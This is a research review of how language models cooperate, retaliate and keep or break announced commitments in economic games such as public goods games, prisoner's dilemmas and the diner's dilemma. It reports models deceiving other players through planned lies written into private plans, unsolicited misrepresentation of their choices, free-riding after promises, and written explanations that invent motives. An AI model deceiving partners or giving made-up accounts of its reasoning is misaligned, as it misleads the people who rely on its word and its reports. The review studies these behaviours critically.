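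Teo interprets the models as static players that retrieve a typical level of cooperation for a type of game and stick to it. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' stayed flat or rose. But when Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others would contribute, it matched changes in that amount about as closely as people do.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested other models in a ten-round public goods game without punishment, played by three copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large. Between 40 and 60 per cent of players contributed at first, and contributions then fell, more steeply when the prompt was in Vietnamese than in English. The players were assigned cooperative or selfish personalities, so the decline partly reflects selfish characters behaving as described.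 Still, language models evidently do not all cooperate at a fixed level.

### A partner who defects once

With only two players, the usual way to punish is to stop cooperating. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other gets nothing. The game lasts ten rounds, and both players know this.

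The researchers paired several models with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. It was no more forgiving when the researchers changed the order and names of the options, the units of the payoffs, the cover story or the length of the game. The result is old, since a first version of the paper appeared in May 2023.

Payoff calculation explains GPT-4's nine rounds of defection better than a grudge does. The program cooperates from the second round on whatever GPT-4 does, so defecting earns 9 × 10 = 90 points over those rounds and cooperating earns 9 × 8 = 72. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. In that version, it started defecting before the other player had defected.

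GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, a result that fits payoff calculation less well. People also become more forgiving when they know the other player can make mistakes, and an excuse that removes blame should reduce anger. But a model could have learned from text that people accept excuses, without having any state resembling anger.

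GPT-4 rarely forgives a defection, even when its player is described as fair-minded. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) found that two GPT-4 players with a concern for fairness cooperated almost all the time, but cooperation dropped below 20 per cent when a fair player met a selfish one. After a round in which the fair player cooperated and its partner defected, the fair player cooperated in the next round only about 2 per cent of the time. Because it stopped cooperating almost completely after one defection, its response had little room to grow with further provocation.

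Researchers often describe such reactions by comparing a player's moves with simple strategies. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so it answers each defection with one of its own. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last choice if that choice gave a good payoff and switches if it didn't. Huynh and colleagues trained a program to recognise these two strategies, along with always cooperating and always defecting, and applied it to ten-round games between models. Win-stay-lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (47 per cent) and GPT-4o (34 per cent). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was always cooperating (32 per cent), and Mistral Large's was tit-for-tat (30 per cent).

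Against the program that defects once, win-stay-lose-shift would behave exactly as GPT-4 did. It earns nothing in the first round and switches to defecting, then earns 10 against a cooperating partner and keeps defecting. A simple rule based only on the previous round can therefore look like an unforgiving temperament. None of the four strategies uses more than the previous round, so the labels couldn't capture anger that builds up over several offences or wears off over several good rounds.

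A better test would make the model lose points by holding a grudge. Suppose the program defected in the first round and then played tit-for-tat. If the model went back to cooperating, it would earn 72 points over the remaining nine rounds. If it kept defecting, it would earn 10 once and then 5 in each of the last eight rounds, for a total of 50. A model that calculates payoffs would go back to cooperating, at least until near the end, whereas one acting on resentment should keep defecting for a while. Varying the number of early defections would show whether the model keeps defecting for longer after a worse provocation.

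### Newer models and the final round

Unforgiving play is no longer typical. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, against each other and against fixed strategies. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6's partner defected twice in a row after four rounds of mutual cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated again, reasoning that cooperation would benefit both players in the long run.

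GPT-5 Nano defected in that example, but this doesn't show retaliation either, because it cooperated less than 2.7 per cent of the time in every round, including the first. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines retaliation as defecting in the round immediately after the opponent defects, and forgiveness as cooperating in that round. By that definition, a player that always defects scores as perfectly retaliatory even though it isn't responding to its opponent. Distinguishing the two requires comparing how often a player defects after the opponent defects with how often it defects after the opponent cooperates, and Affonso calculates both rates for this reason.

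Models from different developers differ more than one would expect if they had simply absorbed human dispositions from similar text. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Training choices are the most likely cause, but Affonso had no access to the training and could not test this.

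The last round of a ten-round game shows how much cooperation depends on the threat of punishment, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. People cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round and about 57 per cent in the last. Affonso suggests that they treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but concedes that they may just fail to work out that defecting in the last round can't be punished. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Its written reasoning also shifted in the tenth round, from trust and reputation to strategy and defection. Gemini's cooperation probably depended on what the partner could still do in return rather than on loyalty, since the partner had done nothing new between the last two rounds.

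## Do language models keep a promise when breaking it pays?

In a repeated game, a player who goes back on an announcement may suffer for it in later rounds. In a game played only once, with no penalty for changing course, a player's only reason to keep its word is its own preferences. People often keep their promises even then, out of guilt or a dislike of breaking their word. Shi and colleagues tested nine language models in such games and found that they went against their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases. Those cases varied widely, though, and some left everyone better off.

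### Six games, each played once

The researchers used six games with three, four or five players.

- In the public goods game, each player has 5 tokens and the pool grows by half before the players share it.
- In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own.
- In the tragedy of the commons, each player catches 0 to 5 fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three fish per player.
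- In the diner's dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish.
- In the El Farol bar game, going out pays $10 if fewer than half the players go and costs $5 otherwise, while staying at home pays nothing.
- In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing and the others get $1 each, but everyone loses $5 if nobody volunteers.

The model read the rules, the move it had supposedly announced and the moves the others had announced, then chose its actual move in private. Shi and colleagues paired every announcement the model could make with every distinct state of the others' announcements. In the three-player public goods game, for example, the model could announce 0 to 5 tokens and the other two could announce a total of 0 to 10, which makes 66 cases. Across all games and group sizes, each model answered each of the 756 cases five times.

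Suppose all three players in the public goods game announce that they will contribute 5 tokens. If they all do so, the pool of 15 grows to 22.5 and each player earns 7.5. If one of them contributes nothing instead, the pool of 10 grows to 15 and each player receives 5. The player who broke the promise also keeps the 5 unspent tokens and ends with 10, while the other two end with 5 each. The group's total falls from 22.5 to 20.

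A player who breaks the promise gains 2.5 tokens, and each of the other two players loses 2.5. A guilt-averse player who believes both partners are counting on the contribution, and who minds disappointing each of them, does better by keeping the promise when γ, the weight on disappointing others, exceeds 0.5. The matching threshold in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game was 0.4, so the temptation to break the promise is of a similar size. In that game, 79 per cent of the people who had promised to be trustworthy kept their word.

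### Who gains from a broken promise

Shi and colleagues sorted broken promises by their effect on the player who broke them and on the group, assuming that everyone else did what they had announced. They calculated how often models broke promises in each way when they had the opportunity. The last column below averages their published rates over all models, games and group sizes, including cases without that opportunity.

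| Kind of broken promise | Effect on the breaker | Effect on the group | Rate when possible | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% | 29% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% | 16% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Better off | 27.7% | 3% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | No better off | 19.3% | 9% |

About half of the broken promises were win-win. In one of the paper's examples, a model has announced that it will catch 2 fish and the other two players have announced 4 each. The total of 10 would destroy the lake. If the model catches 1 fish instead, it earns 1, the lake survives and the others keep their 4 each. This counts as a lie, but it benefits all three players. Selfish breaches, which are what most people mean by broken promises, occurred in about one case in six.

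Shi and colleagues compare the first two rates and conclude that most models are more willing to break a promise when it harms nobody than when it harms the group. The comparison is misleading because some cases allow both kinds of promise-breaking. Suppose a player in the weakest-link game has announced an effort of 5 and the others' lowest announced effort is 4. Keeping the promise earns 2. Lowering the effort to 4 earns 4 and harms nobody, whereas lowering it to 3 earns 3 and harms the others. A purely selfish player would choose 4. The case still counts as a selfish opportunity that the player passed up, so it lowers the selfish rate even though the player showed no restraint.

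Two of the games allow a fairer comparison of harmless and harmful promise-breaking. In the weakest-link game, a player can gain without harming anyone by matching the others' lowest effort, unless it has already announced that number. In the public goods game, a player gains by contributing nothing, unless it has announced nothing, and this always harms the group. Each opportunity arises in five cases out of six. By the published rates, the models took the harmless opportunity about 69 per cent of the time and the harmful one about 66 per cent. The weakest-link game requires harder arithmetic, which may have lowered the first figure, but there is little sign that harm to others made the models as a group less likely to break a promise.

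Individual models differed. DeepSeek-V3.2 took 72 per cent of the harmless opportunities and 35 per cent of the harmful ones, as one would expect from a player that cares about the others. Qwen3-235B, the larger of the two Alibaba models in the study, took half of the harmless opportunities and all of the harmful ones.

### Players that ignore their own announcements

The overall rates ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B, the smaller Alibaba model, to 68.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The other seven fell between 54 and 67 per cent. A model that kept every promise would score zero, but one that ignored its promises would still score below 100.

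A player who ignores its own announcement, and chooses a move from only the rules and the others' announcements, will often break its promise. In a two-choice game, the move matches the player's announcement in one of two cases, so the player breaks its promise half the time. In a six-choice game, it matches in one of six, so the player breaks its promise 83 per cent of the time. Averaged over the six games, this player breaks its promise 66.7 per cent of the time. The player doesn't need to be selfish, since someone who always contributed all 5 tokens would also break 83 per cent of the announcements in the public goods game.

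The table shows how often some of the models broke their announcements in the three-player games.

| Player | Volunteer's dilemma | Diner's dilemma | El Farol bar | Commons | Public goods | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own announcement | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
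| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 64% | 36% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 33% | 100% | 52% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17% | 33% | 100% | 42% | 0% | 3% |

In every game, GPT-5-mini's rates match those of a player who ignores its own announcement, and this also holds with four and five players. All its broken promises in the public goods game were selfish, so it contributed nothing, whatever it had announced. Its behaviour is very close to that of a player who maximises its own payoff and gives no weight to its promises.

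Two models can break promises at the same rate while behaving in opposite ways. In the three-player diner's dilemma, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both went against half of their announcements. GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish, and DeepSeek always ordered the cheap one, which costs the model money and spares the others. With five players, DeepSeek ordered the expensive dish every time it had announced the cheap one. The average rate stays between 56 and 57 per cent across group sizes, and Shi and colleagues report that the models' behaviour is stable, but an individual model can change completely. The two-choice games have only six to ten cases per group size, so a few different answers change the rates a lot.

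Rates well below those in the first row are better evidence that the announcement mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed less than it had announced in about half of the public goods cases where doing so paid. Qwen3-30B kept every announcement in that game, which looks like the most honest behaviour in the study, but it also kept nearly all of its announcements in the weakest-link game, where it passed up a harmless gain in about 80 per cent of cases. Some of those gains required more effort than it had announced, and the extra effort would have helped the whole group. Guilt over letting others down wouldn't stop anyone from doing more than they had promised, but a strict rule of consistency or a habit of repeating the number in the prompt would.

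Neither of those explains why Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went against all their announcements in the three-player El Farol game. Both went out after announcing that they would stay at home and stayed at home after announcing that they would go out, whatever the others had announced. Half of these reversals left them worse off. A player that ignored its announcement would not do this, nor would one that calculated payoffs. The prompt asked for the model's "actual action", which may have suggested that the action was supposed to differ from the announcement.

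Qwen3-30B's five answers agreed in only 22 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent for Claude, so some of its individual answers may have broken promises that were recorded as kept.

### What the models wrote about breaking their word

Shi and colleagues also checked whether the models' written reasoning acknowledged the broken promise. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored each of 20,428 pieces of reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5. The shares below come from adding up the published counts for each model.

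| Score | What the reasoning contains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 50% |
| 2 | Mentions the announcement but not the departure from it | 4% |
| 3 | Acknowledges the change in neutral words, such as "reconsidering" | 30% |
| 4 | Uses words such as "lie", "betray" or "break promise" | 5% |
| 5 | Reasons about strategy, for example that nobody can see the choice or that others may break their word too | 12% |

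The researchers conclude that most models break promises without showing awareness of it, and that the main failure is "unreflective payoff optimization" rather than deliberate deception. Explicit admissions were rare, with only about a sixth of the reasoning scoring 4 or 5, but almost a third scored 3, which means it acknowledged the change in neutral terms. Scores of 1 and 2 made up the majority for only four of the nine models, so the claim about most models holds only if a score of 3 also counts as unaware.

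The models also differed widely in how often their reasoning mentioned the announcement. GPT-5-mini left it out of 83 per cent of its texts, and Qwen3-235B left it out of only 19 per cent. A model that writes about breaking its word isn't necessarily more reluctant to break it. Qwen3-235B described the breach openly or reasoned about it strategically in 40 per cent of its texts, yet it took every chance to free ride in the public goods game.

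The published counts suggest that some of the scored texts came from answers that had kept the promise. GPT-5-mini broke its announcement in 149 of the three-player cases, and the researchers had GPT-5.1 score 745 of its texts for that group size, exactly five per case. For every other model, the three-player ratio is also five or just under. GPT-5.1 seems to have scored all five answers whenever the most common one broke the promise, including any that differed. In one example from the paper that fits this explanation, Qwen3-30B's text gives reasons for keeping an announcement of 0 fish and concludes that 0 is the best choice, but the action listed beside it is 5 fish. Scoring all five matters little for models that nearly always gave the same answer, but it makes Qwen3-30B's scores hard to interpret.

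Even when scored correctly, a model's explanation is weak evidence of what went into its decision. The prompt asked for an action and "brief reasoning". A player's own announcement doesn't affect its payoff in any of these games, so a model can briefly explain the best move without mentioning what it announced. The researchers also scored only the cases in which the promise was broken. If the models mentioned their announcements just as rarely when they kept their promises, the omission would not be evidence of whether they knew they were breaking one.

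Some of the explanations are untrue. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had announced 0 fish "to encourage others to catch more" and then caught 5. This explanation received the top score for strategic awareness, but Claude had no such plan, because the researchers had assigned the announcement. It had apparently made up a motive to connect the announcement with its catch. In other examples, models disregarded their own announcements but treated other players' announcements as fact, writing that the others had "already caught" their fish when they had only said what they would do.

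### What the prompt asked for

The rules of every game ended with the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." The general instructions added that the model must make a strategic decision to maximise its outcome. In a game played once, with no penalty for breaking an announcement, a model that follows these instructions should break its word whenever that increases its payout.

The rates therefore partly measure how well a model follows instructions and does arithmetic, so a model that is bad at arithmetic can look more honest than one that is good at it. A model could keep more promises because it cares about them, because it ignores the instruction, or because it fails to find the most profitable move. Shi and colleagues observe that the models mostly missed harmless gains in the games with six choices, where the best move is harder to work out.

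The results still support two conclusions. First, an announcement doesn't stop several models from following an ordinary instruction to earn as much as possible, although many models refuse other instructions that they treat as wrong. This matters because people who use models to trade or negotiate are likely to give them such goals. Second, the models behaved differently under identical instructions, and DeepSeek often gave up money, which spared the others. Those differences must come from the models themselves, although the experiment can't show whether concern for others, a rule or poor arithmetic produced them.

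Shi and colleagues assigned the models' announcements, which raises a separate problem. They had a good reason to do this beyond giving every model the same opportunities. If models wrote their own announcements, an honest model might say it would contribute nothing and then have no promise to break, so the results would mix skill at choosing an announcement with willingness to depart from it. The researchers also argue that models that break even assigned commitments would probably break their own, but this doesn't follow if models take assigned announcements more lightly, and the prompt never uses the word "promise".

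The prompt also does not mention that anyone is relying on the announcement. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that, according to economic theory, cheap talk can carry information when the players' interests are sufficiently aligned. But in a public goods game played once, every selfish player wants the others to contribute, so each would announce a large contribution whether or not they meant it. Even a guilt-averse player who reasons this way could break the promise without guilt, because they would expect nobody to believe the announcement and so nobody to be disappointed.

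A human comparison group would have helped. If people given the same instructions and assigned the same announcements also broke about half of them, the models' behaviour would be unremarkable. Charness and Dufwenberg's participants wrote their own notes to a real partner and weren't told to maximise their earnings, so their 79 per cent isn't a fair standard for the models.

### Changing the goal or adding a moral reminder

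The most direct test would be to repeat the 756 cases without the two sentences about maximising payouts. In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements but kept the payout instruction.

Other experiments suggest that this kind of wording matters. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) changed only how the instructions described a repeated prisoner's dilemma, keeping the payoffs and the players' characters the same, and found significant changes in both cooperation and earnings. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested six model families in a game with a hierarchy, adding features such as wages, oversight and elections one at a time. Most of the models, including reliably honest ones, turned to deal-making when they received a salary or to deception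 when they were anonymous. The study concludes that their honesty behaves more like a strategy suited to the circumstances than a fixed trait.

The closest evidence on promises comes from *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025). Taylor and Bergen gave 18 models two-player games with two choices, A and B. The model chose privately, then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last. The instructions did not mention deception. They counted a message as a misrepresentation if it announced the choice the model had not made, and they ran each condition 144 times per model.

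In the main game, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a player could gain by misleading the other. Eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their choice more often in this game than in one where every payoff was zero. Eleven also did so more often when their message could still influence the other player than when the other player had already chosen. This suggests sensitivity to incentives, but the effect of the payoffs remained significant in only four models after a correction for multiple comparisons. Qwen3-30B's thinking version and Mistral's Magistral, the two models trained for longer reasoning that had a standard counterpart, misrepresented their choices much more than those counterparts did.

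Taylor and Bergen's results show that models sometimes mislead without anyone suggesting it, but they don't isolate the effect of a payoff goal, and the researchers leave open whether particular goals are necessary or sufficient to produce deception. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) varies the goal directly. Its prompts all tell the model to maximise its score, but one version adds that the model doesn't wish to deceive its opponent, and another lets it consider deception.

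When Taylor and Bergen added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt, eight of the 18 models misrepresented their choices significantly less often. GPT-4 stopped altogether, while Llama 3 70B continued at a fairly high rate. Such a reminder might work on a person by provoking guilt. A model could instead be doing what the user seems to want, as it might when told to maximise its payout.

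## Do promises hold when models make their own and meet the same partner again?

A model that goes back on an announcement somebody else wrote for it has arguably not broken a promise, and if the game then ends, the other players cannot retaliate. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues changed both conditions. Their models wrote their own announcements and played ten rounds with the same players, so a model that lied in one round had to face the others in the next.

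### Plan, announce, act

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five, using the six games from their one-round study. Each round had four steps.

1. Each player wrote a private plan, stating what it intended to do and what it would tell the others.
2. The players announced their moves in turn, each having read the earlier announcements.
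3. Each player read all the announcements, along with its own plan, and chose its actual move.
4. The players learned what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Each player saw its own ratings and comments again when it planned the next round.

Twenty groups played each game with each model, giving 1,000 decisions per combination. The table covers groups in which all five players were the same model. It shows how often players departed from their announcements and, in brackets, the share of those breaches already described in the private plan.

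| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

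Claude's promise-breaking rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent depending on the game, GPT-5.2's from 15.3 to 96.7 and Llama's from about 10 to 98.6. No model was reliably honest or dishonest. These rates also mean something different from those in the one-round study, where a selfish model had to break any generous announcement it was assigned. Because models made their own announcements in this study, a selfish model could have a rate of zero by announcing its selfish move.

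Players had already written about four-fifths of the breaches into their private plans, and nearly all of them in the games with the most promise-breaking. Shi and colleagues call these breaches premeditated, though they add that a written plan may not reflect what actually produced the choice. The procedure may also have encouraged lying. The planning prompt had one question about what the player would do and then another about what it would say, which implied that the answers could differ. The final prompt included the player's plan, so carrying out a planned lie was also the most natural way to continue the text.

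GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma is the clearest exception. Only 4 per cent of its breaches appeared in its private plans, so it mostly changed its plan after reading the others' announcements.

### Broken promises that hurt nobody

Llama's players broke 98 per cent of their promises in the diner's dilemma, one of the highest rates in the study, but they gave the other players no reason to feel betrayed. Each player gets $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A player who alone orders the expensive dish gets $6.80 and leaves the others with $1.80 each. Llama's players averaged $2.99, so they must almost always have announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. This lowered their own payoffs and raised those of the others.

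GPT-5.2 broke its word almost as often as the other model, but it announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so its broken promises had the opposite effect on its partners. Its players earned exactly $2 each.

The players' trust ratings did not distinguish the two cases. Llama's players gave one another 1.07 out of 5 on average, though everyone was ordering the considerate dish. The scale defined 1 as "will definitely defect/lie", and these players did lie, so the ratings followed whether words matched actions, even when the mismatch did no harm. Resentment at being cheated would normally depend on a loss.

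The rate of 0 per cent comes from Claude in the weakest-link game, where every player announced the maximum effort of 5, delivered it and earned $5. A player who dropped to 4 would have earned $4. Keeping the promise was the most profitable choice, so this result doesn't show that Claude would keep a promise when breaking it would earn more.

### The first round and the rounds after it

The first round was the best test of whether models are reluctant to break their word, because nobody had lied yet. Players had no grievance to avenge and no particular reason to assume that the others would disbelieve them. In the diner's dilemma, all 100 Claude players announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In the public goods game, all 100 announced a contribution and then contributed nothing. GPT-5.2 broke 90 per cent of its first-round announcements in the diner's dilemma and 97 per cent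 in the public goods game. In the volunteer's dilemma, 98 of Llama's 100 players promised to volunteer, none did, and everyone lost $5.

These models kept promises they had written no more reliably than other models had kept assigned ones. However, they were still instructed to maximise their payout. The first-round prompts that Shi and colleagues print also describe a single game with no mention of later rounds, so as far as the models could tell, they might never meet these players again.

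In the second round, the models received notes on how the others had behaved, and some changed abruptly. Claude's rate of promise-breaking in the diner's dilemma fell from 100 per cent in the first round to 6 per cent in the second, then stayed between 12 and 28 per cent. Shi and colleagues describe this as rapid learning toward honesty. But Claude's players went on earning $2 each, which means they were still ordering the expensive dish and had only stopped announcing the cheap one. Their average trust in one another rose from 1.00 to as much as 2.92, although their orders were as selfish as before.

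At least three motives would produce this change. A player who dislikes lying would rather admit to a selfish order than misreport it. A guilt-averse player might also prefer to admit it, because a partner who expects the worst can't be disappointed. A player who cares only about money loses no money by telling the truth once the others have stopped believing its promises.

The public goods game makes it easier to see why a record improves. Since the pool grows by half, a group's average payoff is 5 tokens plus half its average contribution, so the published payoffs show how much players gave on average.

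| | First-round breaches | Tenth-round breaches | First-round contribution | Tenth-round contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0 of 5 | 2.1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 of 5 | 0.1 of 5 |

Both models became almost completely honest. GPT-5.2's players did so by announcing that they would give almost nothing, while Claude's players gradually gave more. This looks like a group making amends after a bad start, but players trying to maximize their long-run earnings would behave the same way, because each player earns more when everyone contributes.

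### When only one side believes the announcement

Shi and colleagues also had different models play together. In the diner's dilemma, one Llama player among four GPT-5.2 players earned an average of $0.82 a round, while the others earned $2.37 each. Among four Claude players, it earned $0.02, while the others earned $2.62 each. Llama's losses were larger when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

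If four players always order the expensive dish, the fifth gets $2 for ordering it too and −$1.80 for ordering the cheap one. Llama's average of $0.02 therefore means that it ordered the cheap dish in about 52 per cent of rounds, and its average of $0.82 means about 31 per cent. Each cheap order cost Llama $3.80 and saved each of the others $1.20, and these figures reproduce the others' earnings almost to the cent.

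The researchers' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. This is plausible, since Llama orders the cheap dish when it expects others to do the same, and the other models exploit this. But the researchers' measure of who follows whom doesn't support the explanation well. Llama's orders matched the Claude players' announcements 55 per cent of the time, while the Claude players' orders matched Llama's announcements 80 per cent of the time. The Claude players always ordered the expensive dish and Llama often announced it, so the measure counted coincidental matches as compliance.

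A larger payoff gap doesn't always mean that one player gained at another's expense. In the El Farol game, a single Claude player among four Llamas earned as much as $8.55 a round while the Llamas earned almost nothing, because the Llamas stayed at home and left the bar uncrowded. Claude's attendance didn't reduce their payoffs. When two Llama players played the diner's dilemma with three GPT-5.2 players, the Llamas earned $4.38 and the GPT-5.2 players about $1.53. The losses from misread announcements depend on the mixture of players as well as on the models.

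### Messages that steady the players

Talking can also change how models play even when nobody checks whether what they say is true. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026) covers four small downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of them played four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for ten rounds each. In half of the 19,200 pairings, both players sent a one-sentence, non-binding message before each choice.

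Players switched between cooperating and defecting from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Without messages, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and IBM's Granite 3.3 switched more than 90 per cent of the time. Often both players in a pair cooperated in one round and defected in the next. Tit-for-tat can't produce that pattern, since two players who copy each other's last cooperative move would go on cooperating. Messages mostly ended the alternation, and pairs settled more often on mutual cooperation and earned more.

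Steadier play doesn't necessarily mean that models keep their promises, since a pair that promised to cooperate in every round but always defected would count as perfectly steady. The experiment does show that the content of a message can affect later play. In Qwen and Falcon, another of the four models, the researchers found a direction in the internal activations that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from messages about self-interest. When they removed this direction during the prisoner's dilemma, the players switched more.

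Messages don't make every model more cooperative. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) compared prisoner's dilemmas with and without messages in three languages. Communication generally made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in Arabic and English and less so in Vietnamese. It made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three. The researchers gave every player a cooperative or a selfish character, so the messages partly conveyed these assigned characters.

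### GPT-5.2 with a human partner

A model that plays only against other models can learn to expect broken promises. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people, most of whom played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. Each person played seven games for real money, with a new copy of the model each time.

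| | No chat | One chat before the game | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the person cooperated | 49% | 84% | 85% |
| Games in which cooperation broke down | 64% | 27% | 32% |
| Breakdowns that the person began | 99.6% | 81.5% | 95.0% |

A single conversation raised people's cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent. In an earlier experiment between people with the same payoffs but some noise in the signals, chatting before every round raised cooperation by a further 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that repeated chat added almost nothing here because there was little to repair, since GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. The comparison between chat and no chat isn't perfectly clean, because they ran the version without chat at a different university from the two with it, but they don't expect this to matter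 and the effect is large.

The study's main finding about promises is that participants honoured their promises to cooperate in 94 to 98 per cent of cases and carried out their threats to punish in only half. This needs correcting because the figures combine people with GPT-5.2, which made nearly all the promises. The 94 per cent figure is based on 441 promises of the form "I'll cooperate if you do", of which about 418 came from GPT-5.2 and 23 from people. The 98 per cent figure is based on 423 promises, at most 10 of them from people. So the figures mainly show that GPT-5.2 keeps its own conditional promises.

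The model's record with more specific rules is similar. When people could chat before every round, GPT-5.2 followed its stated rule on the next move in about 92 per cent of the cases that could be checked. People stated such a rule only 26 times, too few for a reliable figure. The best evidence on human promises comes from a fourth group, in which people chatted with other people. They cooperated after 85 per cent of messages that contained a commitment and about 78 per cent of other messages, a difference that could be due to chance.

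GPT-5.2 therefore broke 97 per cent of its announcements in the diner's dilemma with copies of itself, but kept almost all of its promises to people in the prisoner's dilemma. The instructions and partners also differed, but the payoffs alone could explain much of the contrast. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who betrays a cooperating partner gains 7 points once and loses 13 in every later round in which both defect, so one round of retaliation more than cancels the gain. In the diner's dilemma, the betrayer gains $3.80 and loses only $1 in each later round in which everyone orders the expensive dish, so it takes four rounds of retaliation to make the betrayal unprofitable. A model that cared only about its total would have good reason to keep its word in the first game and much less in the second. GPT-5.2's reliability with people benefits anyone who has to cooperate with it, but it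 isn't evidence that the model feels guilt about breaking promises.

### Retaliation and making up

The model punished defection for longer than people did. Without chat, it retaliated almost every time, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in roughly 60 per cent of cases it kept retaliating until the game ended. People retaliated in 32 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the condition, and for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. Anwar and Georgalos compare this with GPT-4 not forgiving even a single defection.

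The comparison probably makes GPT-5.2 look more unforgiving than it is. How long retaliation lasts depends on what the other player does next, and about 40 per cent of the people who couldn't chat seem to have defected throughout. A player using tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, would also keep defecting against them. Tit-for-tat is the strategy that best describes GPT-5.2 in that condition, with an estimated share of 90 per cent. With a single chat before the game, the estimated shares are 47 per cent for tit-for-tat and 43 per cent for punishing forever after one defection. Few rounds in that condition followed a defection, though, so it is hard to tell the two strategies apart.

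With chat before every round, punishment averaged only 0.85 rounds, which helps explain why the players, mostly GPT-5.2, carried out only half of their threats. Anwar and Georgalos interpret the threats as largely bluff. But a player who threatens after a defection may be warning about the next one, or may drop the threat when the partner agrees to cooperate again. They checked only whether the speaker defected in the next round, so they counted successful warnings as bluffs.

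In some chats, players also tried to repair cooperation, and again it was mostly the model that did so. It typically announced that it would defect this round and return to cooperation if the person cooperated. The model was usually the wronged player, since people began nearly all the breakdowns, so there is little evidence from this experiment of what GPT-5.2 does after it has let someone down.

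### A test that separates guilt from keeping one's word

A model that kept unprofitable promises might do so for different reasons. A promise normally both raises the partner's expectations and commits the speaker. Vanberg separated these effects in 2008 by switching partners. People exchanged messages in pairs, and then some of the deciders received a new partner, who didn't know about the switch. These deciders could see whether someone else had made the new partner a promise.

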